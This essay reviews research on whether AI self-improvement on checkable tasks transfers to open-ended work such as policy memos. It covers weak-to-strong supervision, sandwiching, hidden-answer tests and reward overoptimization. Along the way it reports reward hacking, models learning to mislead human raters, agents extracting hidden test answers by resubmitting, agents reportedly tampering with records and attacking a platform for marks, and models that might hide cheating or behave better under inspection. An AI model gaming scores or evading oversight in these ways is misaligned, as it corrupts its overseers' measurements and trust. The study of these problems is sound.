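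The strongest recent evidence of self-improvement at Anthropic doesn't test this claim. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though the company redacted most of the reasoning from the public version. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Even if METR is right, its estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, so it doesn't show how much judgment improved.

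The philosopher Toby Ord expects both weaker transfer and a lower plateau, which are separate predictions. With weak transfer, soft skills would improve more slowly than coding, perhaps for many years, but a developer could overcome this with more checkable training. At a plateau, soft skills would stop improving even as coding continued to improve, and more of the same training would not help.

Karpathy ties AI progress to verifiability, because reinforcement learning needs automatic feedback. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he sees larger gains in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting, which have no clear measure to optimise. This explains where direct training works best, but it doesn't rule out some transfer to other tasks. The larger gains could also partly reflect progress in code being easier to notice. Some of the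 contrast he draws comes from comparing different products, since people who laugh at a free voice assistant's mistakes are using an older and weaker model than the programmers who pay for the best one.

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, think the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is growing. The two rejected papers support the claim that a gap exists. To show that it is growing, the researchers would have to repeat the exercise with older and newer agents on the same questions. They would also have to specify the scale on which the gap grew, as the example of code and memos shows.

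Patel himself argues that a checkable result isn't enough for fast progress. His evidence is computer use, such as ordering an item from a website, where success is easy to verify but progress has been slow. A thousand coding agents can attack the same problem, each in an identical copy of the software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. He concludes that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a developer can replay it many times in parallel under the same conditions. Models need the repetition because they learn so little from each attempt.

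Patel says progress may also be slow because models see less visual material in early training and because video quickly fills their working memory. Yet his criterion fits the OpenAI table a little better than verifiability does, because a mistake in software for running large models may appear only under real traffic, which is expensive to recreate. He considers it an open question whether training on checkable tasks generalises widely.

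### Markets run only once

Patel lists profitable day trading, along with winning court cases and elections, among the skills that a developer cannot rehearse in a data centre. Any developer can replay old prices as often as they like, but they cannot replay the events behind those prices and let them turn out differently.

When Sun and colleagues train on eight attempts at the same stock-picking prompt, all eight are scored against one outcome. Suppose that buying a certain share beats the market by an average of 0.2% over ten days, but luck moves the result by about 5% either way. The share will still trail the market about 48% of the time, and training will then discourage every attempt that correctly chose to buy. Raising the number of attempts from eight to eight thousand doesn't help, because they would all be scored against the same outcome. In mathematics, by contrast, each additional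 attempt at a problem is another fair test of the model's reasoning.

Only more outcomes reduce this noise. For an edge of 0.2% to be two standard errors above zero, the developer would need (2 × 5 / 0.2)² = 2,500 independent ten-day periods, or about a century of trading in one share. Trading many shares shortens the wait, and if 500 shares moved independently, ten weeks would be enough. Real shares tend to move together, so the actual wait is somewhere between ten weeks and a century.

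Some parts of trading are much better suited to repeated trial and scoring. Small orders hardly affect the price, so a simulator can replay the same minutes with thousands of different order-placing rules and score each one fairly accurately. That probably helps explain why MadEvolve's gains were most dependable there. A large order, however, changes what other traders do next, and old data cannot show those reactions.

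Under Patel's criterion, then, it matters how a trading loop learned to make its profit. If it improved by practicing repeatedly in a simulator, it learned under the same convenient conditions as a coding agent, and its success is weak evidence about work that can't be replayed. Improving from a limited number of live outcomes is more impressive, because a policy adviser also has to learn from scarce and ambiguous evidence. A city, for example, introduces its congestion charge once and never sees what would have happened without it. But this kind of improvement is also harder to distinguish from luck, so the buyer should ask how many independent outcomes the loop learned from.

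### A more informative comparison of trends

To learn whether judgment improves along with checkable skill, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same two sets of tasks, one with exact answers and one graded by a blind panel of experts. Human professionals would do both sets under the same time limits, so that every result could be expressed as the odds of beating a professional. METR's horizon, TasteVal's multiplier and InnovationEval's 15% can't be compared directly because each uses a different unit.

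Researchers should retest older models each time, since a panel's standards may drift as its members get used to better work. With 400 comparisons per model in each set and win rates near 50%, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 0.1. The difference between the two sets in the gain from one model to another then has a standard error of about 0.2. Researchers could detect a difference of 0.4, or roughly ten percentage points when win rates are near 50%, but the result would apply only to the tasks they chose.

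Such trends would still mix the effects of checkable training with those of everything else that changed between models. The labs could separate most of these effects by testing copies of a model that they already save during training, one from just before a stage that uses only checkable tasks and one from just after it. If coding scores improve but the experts don't prefer the later copy's memos, the checkable stage did not improve the memos. If both improve, a longer stage should show whether the memos keep getting better or reach the plateau that Ord expects.

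A favourable result would only partly support a developer of trading models. The labs are betting on training across thousands of different tasks, and that variety may help a model handle unfamiliar ones. If a frontier model learned general judgment from a thousand kinds of task, that would not show that training on trading alone is enough.

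## Hiding known answers from the loop

Experts can say which memos they prefer, but when the question is contested, nobody can check whether they are right. An evaluator can instead test the self-improvement loop on questions with recorded answers. The evaluator hides the answers, gives the loop only the weak feedback that would be available for work that is hard to score, and compares the model's answers with the recorded ones after the loop has finished. If the model has become more accurate, weak feedback was enough to produce a real improvement, at least on that task. If its ratings have risen but its accuracy hasn't, the model has learned to please its raters.

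This hides more than an ordinary holdout, which still lets the loop learn from true answers to other questions. Here the loop never receives a true answer or any score calculated from one.

### Three ways to hide the answer

In the version closest to work that is hard to score, the developer replaces the verifier with non-experts or an AI judge during training. For example, the developer could train one copy of a model on a thousand maths problems using marks from non-experts who have a minute to read each solution, train a second copy using the verifier's marks, and leave a third untrained. The verifier then marks all three copies on new problems. The second copy is essential because if neither trained copy improves, the test can't show whether the non-experts' marks were useful.

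Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained seven-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. For example, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. People given three to ten minutes per item then approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' work, although its correctness barely rose. Training on true correctness instead did make the models more correct.

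In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made this training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the blog version of their critique, they don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. The experiment is therefore more useful for its design than for its result. It also shows that a copy of the model trained on true answers is only a partial safeguard, because it can prove that the training works but not that the weak feedback resembles what real readers would give.

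Developers can also hide the answers by testing on events that haven't happened yet. A loop might improve a model's traffic forecasts using only ratings of their reasoning, and the developer would freeze the model before anyone counts the cars. Because the outcomes don't exist yet, nobody can leak them and the model can't have read about them in training. Using past events avoids the wait for results, but the evaluator then has to rule out that the model is remembering the outcomes, for instance by disguising names and dates.

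The last version keeps the verifier but makes it less accurate in steps. Suppose it gives the wrong mark with probability e. On average, a right answer then scores 1 − 2e more than a wrong one, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.5 when e is 25%, and to 0.2 when e is 40%. To separate a right answer from a wrong one by two standard errors, the developer would need about 6 independent marks for each answer at 25% and about 48 at 40%. At 50%, no number of marks would help. The developer reruns the loop at each error rate and records where improvement stops. MadEvolve's gains were less reliable on its noisier problems, though Kvasiuk and colleagues changed the task along with the noise.

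Collecting more marks averages out random errors but not shared ones. If 60% of readers prefer a confident memo to an accurate one, a majority vote of a thousand readers will almost certainly pick the confident memo. The developer should therefore run a second series with a biased verifier, which accepts any long explanation on a growing share of the problems. A loop that tolerates 30% random error might well fail at a much lower rate of biased error.

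### Performance gap recovered

A measure for such tests has existed since 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on true answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and a second copy of the large model on true answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), as

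PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's score after training on true answers.

For a self-improvement loop, the loop's own starting score is a more useful baseline than the small model's score. If a model starts at 50 and reaches 62 with weak feedback but 70 with true feedback, weak feedback has recovered 12/20, or 0.6, of the possible gain. This is the same arithmetic as the transfer ratio, but the task stays the same and the feedback changes.

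If the readers who gave the weak feedback would score 58 themselves, the original formula gives (62 − 58) / (70 − 58), or 0.33. This measures how far the model surpassed those readers, while 0.6 measures how much of the available learning it achieved despite their weak feedback. A developer who quotes a PGR should say which baseline it uses.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On standard language tests, the large model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers and sometimes more than 40% from teachers nearer its own size. The third task, predicting which of several chat replies people would prefer, is the most like judging memos, and the large model usually recovered only about 10% on it.

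Some of the loss came from training for too long. When the teacher was much smaller than the large model, the large model's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it picked up the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on chat preferences and 15 on the language tests, but finding that moment requires the true answers. A developer training on readers' ratings of memos would see the ratings climb and could not tell that the memos' actual quality had passed its peak.

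An extra training term that reinforces the large model's own confident predictions raised median recovery on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap in model size was widest. But no method worked in every setting.

Later theory supports the pattern of early gains followed by a limit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds showing that the teacher's quality limits how well the student can do, and warns against excessive training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can surpass its teacher if pretraining has already brought it close enough to a solution. Its progress then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. Recovery can even be negative. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did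 worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. Readers used to one sort of memo might be similarly poor teachers for another sort.

The highest reported PGR, 0.97, needs careful reading. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days. The search cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

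The student model learned from weak labels, but the search for a training method used true scores, so this result doesn't show that weak feedback is almost as good as the truth. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR calculated from the hidden answers. Agents also extracted individual answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research.

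The methods also carried over unevenly. When the researchers applied two of them to new data, one worked on both maths and code and the other only on maths. A method they tried with Anthropic's production training gained half a point, which was within the noise. A hidden-answer test is meaningful only if the evaluator returns nothing to the loop, not even a total score, until the loop has stopped for good.

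### Non-experts first, experts afterwards

A small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a related test with real people, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get the best possible work out of the model, and the more capable group judges the result. For example, laypeople might try to get sound medical advice from the model, and doctors would then check it. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must be completely absent from the training, because any hint from them would give away the answers.

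*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could question the model however they liked. An answer key replaced the experts.

| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
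|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. The model was often wrong, and people worked around this partly by asking it the same thing in several ways and starting over when its answers seemed made up.

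Each task had only four participants left after the researchers excluded one who was unusually strong. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, but people writing contested memos don't get that feedback. When the group's combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time, and without an answer key the wrong answers would have been treated as settled.

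The model didn't change during this experiment, which showed that people can get better answers from a model but didn't test whether a loop trained on their verdicts would improve. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) brings the design closer to soft work. Non-experts steer a model that builds software for them, although they can't fully specify what they want or reliably check what they get, and an expert who took no part evaluates the product. For the congestion-charge memo, council staff would guide the model and a panel of transport economists would judge the result, with all the limits of expert panels.

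### Investment memos and sealed returns

Finance offers a useful halfway case, because readers can disagree about an investment memo's argument while its recommendation still has a recorded result. The following is a proposed design, not a completed experiment:

1. The model writes memos on hundreds of shares, each with a forecast of how far the share will beat or trail its sector over the next month.
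2. Readers rate the memos before the month is over, and the loop improves one copy of the model using only those ratings.
3. A second copy trains on the actual returns, and a third stays unchanged.
4. The developer freezes all three copies, has them write memos on the same new shares, and locks the forecasts away until the returns arrive.

The natural score is the correlation between forecasts and returns. Even a useful forecast may explain only 1% of the variation in returns, a correlation of 0.10. Suppose the copy trained on returns reaches 0.10, the copy trained on readers' ratings reaches 0.06, and the unchanged copy stays at zero. Training on ratings has then produced 60% of the gain from training on returns.

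Noise makes that 0.6 very hard to measure. If the three copies make unrelated forecasts, 1,000 independent outcomes give it a standard error of about 0.4, so the estimate could easily come out as zero or complete recovery. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 15,000 outcomes. At 500 shares a month, that is two and a half years, or longer if the shares still move together after the developer subtracts the sector's return. Copies of one model will probably make similar forecasts, which reduces the number of outcomes needed because part of the error cancels. If the forecasts of each pair of copies had a correlation of 0.5, half as many outcomes would be enough. Nobody has to rate the sealed memos, so readers' time isn't the main constraint.

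The copy trained on returns may also fail to improve, which would make the ratio meaningless. The developer should therefore report the three correlations, but calculate the ratio only if training on returns clearly improved the copy.

A better plan is to seal some less noisy facts along with the returns, such as each company's next reported revenue compared with its previous trend. If training on the true figures raised the correlation between forecast and actual results from zero to 0.5, and training on ratings raised it to 0.3, about 500 outcomes would bring the standard error down to 0.1. If the memos' ratings rose but the revenue forecasts did not improve, with a narrow margin of error, the loop would have taught the model to write memos that people like, at least for this part of the work.

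This design could also help with a problem that Cotra left open, which is how to check a model that is better than every human at a fuzzy task such as stock-picking. She hoped that methods that help non-experts match experts would keep working beyond the experts' level. Sealed outcomes could test that hope for the forecasts in a memo, because people can check a forecast against the outcome without being better than the model.

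### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

A recent experiment in AI safety shows how much a hidden check can add, even when the loop has real scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in open models with two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared the results.

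The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, but not the test questions. Each score was the share of the gap a method had closed between the untrained model's performance and a perfect result. The loop combined these shares using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero. This discouraged specialising in one benchmark.

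For each failure, the researchers held back another benchmark that tested the same failure in a new setting. They never mentioned it to the agents and stored it where the agents' accounts could not read it. For example, the agents working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) optimised for defence against text attacks, while the hidden benchmark tested models that were using software tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

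Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so those further tests are more reliable evidence. In one, an AI auditor invented new scenarios and talked to the model for up to five turns. The trained models behaved better on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

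The agents' methods also beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the comparison favored the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The result is good evidence that a loop with a usable score can outdo a single expert guess, but not that the agents have better judgment.

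The hidden check covered only what the researchers had thought to hide. They also tested maths, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected methods that clearly damaged any of these. Instruction-following still fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed because the samples were too small to flag a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

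More importantly, every hidden benchmark tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. The experiment shows that improvement can spread to new cases of a known failure. It provides very little evidence about failures that nobody has measured, and Chen and colleagues accept that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to optimise. In a harder test, the agents would work on nine failures, and the researchers would measure a tenth that they had kept hidden. The hidden failure could get worse, since reducing one failure sometimes worsens another. A developer could run the same kind of test on memos by training on clarity and evidence, for example, and then scoring fair treatment of the people who lose out, without telling anyone involved in the loop beforehand what the final score would measure.

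Evaluators can hide a model's scores from the loop, as well as questions. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write benchmarks that other models would find difficult. Two models' scores guided the agent. A third model, from another company, also attempted every version, but its scores never reached the loop. On a benchmark about scientific peer review, built with detailed human direction, the two models inside the loop scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100, and the third scored 39.1. The agent had evidently made the questions hard in general, not just for the two models whose scores it used.

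### Known answers and contested questions

The main objection to all these designs is that questions with known answers may differ in kind from questions without them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research on fuzzy tasks could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. A hidden-answer test can include only mistakes that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the ones that nobody finds, which are the most dangerous on contested work.

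Burns and colleagues give two more reasons to think such tests are too optimistic. The pretraining data for their large models probably included something like the answers, which would make the right answers easier to draw out. And a highly capable model may be much better at imitating human mistakes than their large models were at imitating a small model's. Such tests also need a known answer to hide, and there isn't one when experts disagree about values.

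The objection weakens the evidence from a success much more than the evidence from a failure. If readers' ratings can't improve a model's work when a correct answer exists, a developer has little reason to expect them to help when readers' opinion is the only guide. This holds as long as the readers are about as reliable on the test questions as on memos. People who can't follow a proof might still be good judges of an essay, so maths would be an unfair test of them. A success supports only the claim that this kind of feedback can improve the parts of a memo that facts could settle, such as its forecasts and its use of evidence.

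Evaluators can narrow the gap by choosing questions that were contested at the time and settled later. Li and colleagues' Graveyard Bench draws on medical practices that later trials overturned, clinical trials that failed, and psychology findings that other researchers could not reproduce. A model proposes a research idea, and the benchmark scores whether known results have already ruled it out. Claude Opus 5 scored 91 and 84 out of 100 on two versions. But these failures are public, so the model may have remembered them without being good at spotting dead ends.

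For the congestion-charge memo, the evaluator could collect old disputes about how a charge would affect traffic and local shops, disguise the cities, and train on readers' ratings of the arguments. After training, the evaluator could check the predictions against the later traffic counts and sales figures. This would show whose predictions were right, but not whether the charge was worth having.

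## Watching a substitute score for drift

When a self-improvement loop moves from trading to writing memos, the developer has to replace returns with a substitute score. Good trading results are no evidence that this score will track memo quality, since the trading loop never used it. Most substitutes track quality at first, but the loop can keep raising the score after the memos have stopped improving, and the developer can't detect this from the score alone.

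### What can replace returns

The oldest substitute is a reward model. Training gives each memo a number r that fits readers' choices between pairs:

P(readers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that 73% of readers will prefer A. It learns only from readers' choices, so if readers tended to pick memos with headings, headings will raise the score.

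A rubric splits the judgment into criteria written for one task. For the congestion-charge memo, the criteria might be a range for the fall in traffic (weight 3), who would pay more (3), a reply to the strongest objection (2) and the running costs (2). An AI judge decides which criteria the memo meets. A memo that meets only the first and third scores 5 out of 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues train models on scores of this kind and report that rubrics help smaller judges most.

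Some developers train models without a judge. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a good reference answer. A language model picks out its key terms and writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting. The reward is higher when a new answer uses the same terms in the same order and passes the style checks. This method is exact and takes little compute, but a memo could mention bus fares, exemptions and air quality in the right order and be wrong about all three.

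A developer can also turn the task into a game with a checkable result. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, adapted a party game in which players look for a spy:

1. A program gives five copies of a model the same report to summarise, but hides a continuous fifth of the text from one copy, the spy.
2. Each copy writes a summary.
3. The copies read all five summaries and vote on which one came from the spy.
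4. A correct vote earns a reward. The program can check it because it chose the spy.
5. Writers earn more if they attract fewer votes than the others.

Suppose the spy gets three votes, another writer gets two, and the other three get none. With both constants in the paper's formula set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, the writer with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so a writer can gain only by doing better than the rest.

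Only the spy's identity can be checked exactly. No record shows which of the four fully informed writers wrote the best summary, and the paper's pseudocode labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". The game therefore still relies on AI judgment, although the judges can practise on a question with a checkable answer.

### Reported gains and who judged them

| Substitute | Reported result | Judge |
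|---|---|---|
| Reward model, tested by Jiang and colleagues | Average on five open-ended benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 37.3 | Mostly AI judges |
| AI judge with rubrics, same study | From 11.6 to 37.2 | Mostly AI judges |
| Key terms and style checks, same study | From 11.6 to 39.8 | Mostly AI judges |
| Rubrics, tested by Gunjal and colleagues | Up to 31% better on health questions than training on an AI judge's overall marks | AI judge with rubrics |
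| Rubrics, same study | Up to 7% better on hard science questions | Answer key |
| Spy game, tested by Wang and colleagues | Preferred to the starting model in 80% and 85% of comparisons on two sets of writing prompts | Ten PhD students |

The first three rows are for a raw seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Jiang and colleagues gave it random rewards as a placebo, its average rose only from 11.6 to 12.6, so the other gains must have come from information in the scores, not just from extra training. But as in the experiments with maths practice, much of a raw model's gain comes from learning to answer at all. The average for the assistant version of the same model rose only from 41.0 to 44.5 with the reward model and to 46.4 with key terms and style checks.

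Gunjal and colleagues saw their larger gain on a health test that, like the training score, uses rubrics to score answers. The 7% gain on the science questions is smaller, but it is more independent evidence because those questions are multiple-choice.

The students' judgments of the spy game are the only human ones in the table. The students didn't know which model had written which text, but only one of them read each prompt's texts, so their agreement can't be measured. The game did about as well as training on rubrics with GPT-4o as judge, winning 48% to 49% of comparisons against that version. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, which may have favoured the version it had helped to train.

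Wang and colleagues also ran the game on maths and then tested the resulting model on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred the maths-trained model to its starting version only 40.9% of the time. A model trained through the same game on summaries won 59.1% of the time, and one trained directly on writing won 75% to 81%. Measured in points above an even split, the transfer ratio to writing is about −0.3 from maths and +0.3 from summaries. The loop ran successfully on all three subjects, but whether the gains carried over to writing depended on which subject the model was trained on.

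### How optimisation breaks a substitute

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a failure in a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but scored about 20% more than human players.

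A substitute score for memo quality fails more gradually. It reflects partly real quality and partly error, such as a preference for length or confident wording. Early in training, the model can easily raise the score by writing better memos. Once it has made the easy improvements, exploiting the errors becomes easier than improving the memos further. The loop then picks memos because the score overrates them, much as a search through a thousand worthless trading strategies picks the luckiest. Scoring more memos doesn't help, because the substitute makes the same errors each time.

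Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. With reinforcement learning, true quality followed this curve:

true quality = d (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting models. This divergence is the average, over answers from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d, so quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is near 4.5:

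| d | True quality (starting model = 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0.07 |

The substitute score rises throughout the table, but just past d = 12, the trained model is worse than the one it started from.

A d of 4.5 is a divergence of about 20. Over an answer of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes each token about 5% more probable than before, so the peak can come while the model still writes much as it did at the start. The curve gives a developer reason to expect a peak, but nobody knows a and b for policy memos, so the developer can locate it only by taking new measurements.

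### Fixed rubrics and growing ones

Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not improve steadily.

They also trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. Performance on the criterion kept rising, but the stories' overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell, as expected from the 2022 curve. An AI judge measured overall quality, so exactly when it peaked is uncertain.

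The paper's remedy is to change the score before the model exploits it. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the earlier four gets one eighth. A frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs and picks the better one under each criterion. This can work because a model is better at recognising a good story among several of its own than at writing one on the first try.

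Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the stories improved. The annotators didn't compare the growing rubric with a fixed one, though, so the evidence for the growing rubric itself comes from AI judges:

| Rubric | How the judge scores | Win rate, Creative Writing v3 | Win rate, FictionBench | Gain on HealthBench |
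|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One answer at a time | 61.1% | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed | In pairs | 68.2% | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Growing | One answer at a time | 61.4% | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing | In pairs | 69.3% | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement came from judging in pairs for stories and from the growing rubric for health answers. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to mark one answer at a time. A policy memo has criteria of both kinds, so a developer would have reason to try both changes.

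The win rate also depended on the order of the criteria, ranging from 51% to 72% on the first benchmark when the order changed. One of the three AI judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of pairs but gave them a slightly lower average mark than the starting model's, 40.0 against 40.8. Once the developer runs out of criteria, the rubric stops growing and the model has a fixed target again.

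The spy game is a rare case in which a judge that changes during training can be checked against an answer key. When Wang and colleagues ran the game on maths problems and froze the voters, accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 68.2% to about 72% and stopped there. When the voters kept learning too, it reached 79.5%. This is good evidence that a judge that improves with the model can postpone the plateau, at least in maths.

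### A reward learned from expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues began with a more basic problem: the judge may prefer the wrong things before training starts. They removed a section from published computer science papers, had models write a replacement of the same length, and asked AI judges to compare it with the original. The judges preferred the models' versions 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With an AI-written rubric for each paper, the models' versions scored higher every time. The rubrics rewarded covering as much of the paper as possible, while the original sections left out details that belonged elsewhere.

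Training on such a judge would push a model away from expert writing. So Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions for making rubrics until the human originals outscored the models' versions. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics, learned a second set aimed at the faults that remained, and trained again. A third set served only as a test. The table sets human writing at 10:

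| Version | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model scored above the human authors in the first column but had lost a third of its score in the second, which covers qualities the first rubrics left out. The first column alone would have been misleading. The second round of training only brought the second score back to where it had started. The rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set of rubrics is better evidence of real improvement, because the model never trained on them.

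The rubrics are still imperfect measures of expertise. The second set rated the untrained model and most commercial models above the human authors, and an AI model also chose which papers counted as well written. In blind comparisons, readers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the starting model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. These margins are too large to be chance, but the readers were the researchers themselves, so an outside panel should repeat the comparison.

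Simple counts showed a change in style that the story rubric missed. As the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the original authors. The model also went from using far fewer semicolons than those authors to using about 50% more. Li and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor based on how closely the model matched the original authors on twelve such counts. Average sentence length fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the longer sentences had not raised the score.

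In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the writing model and the reward at the same time. The reward learned to tell human stories from the model's, and the model learned to score well, until the reward could no longer tell them apart. Li and colleagues count this as success. But on the fixed rubric from the earlier experiment, the model scored only 6.0, against 10 for the human authors. Training had helped, since the model started at 2.8, but by the rubric's measure the reward stopped detecting a difference while the model's stories were still far worse than the human ones.

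### Christiano's worry and the replies

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, fears that this problem will become dangerous as models grow more capable. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

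Paul Christiano argues that ordinary training moves a model towards whatever earns a higher score, which may not be what people intended (Fakti.bg, *Paul Christiano*). When developers penalise the cheating they notice, the model may learn to hide it better, and it may eventually treat the rules and the people who enforce them as obstacles. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples, a security test in which AI agents tampered with records and attacked the platform Hugging Face to get good marks.

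The sceptical replies that Infobae reports are mostly about his estimates. Gizmodo pointed out that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and called these figures personal judgments. It also noted that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, but thought it would be cynical to stop there. Neither point answers the argument about training. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a sympathetic commentary, calls the dynamics "very classic" and says that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

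The experiments with changing rubrics are closer to a technical reply, because they suggest that developers can keep changing the rubric before a model exploits it. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". He also told reporters that training from human feedback "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

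The rubric experiments support the first step of his argument, that training favours high scores over real quality when the two differ. They don't show that a model pursues scores deliberately, since a preference for long sentences can develop without that aim. This distinction affects how to test a model that writes memos. If the model has merely drifted, it will make the same mistakes for every reader. If it seeks high scores and can recognise an inspection, it may write better memos for the inspectors. It is therefore safer to take the experts' samples from the model's ordinary output, with nothing in the brief to mark them as a test.

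### Plotting experts against the score

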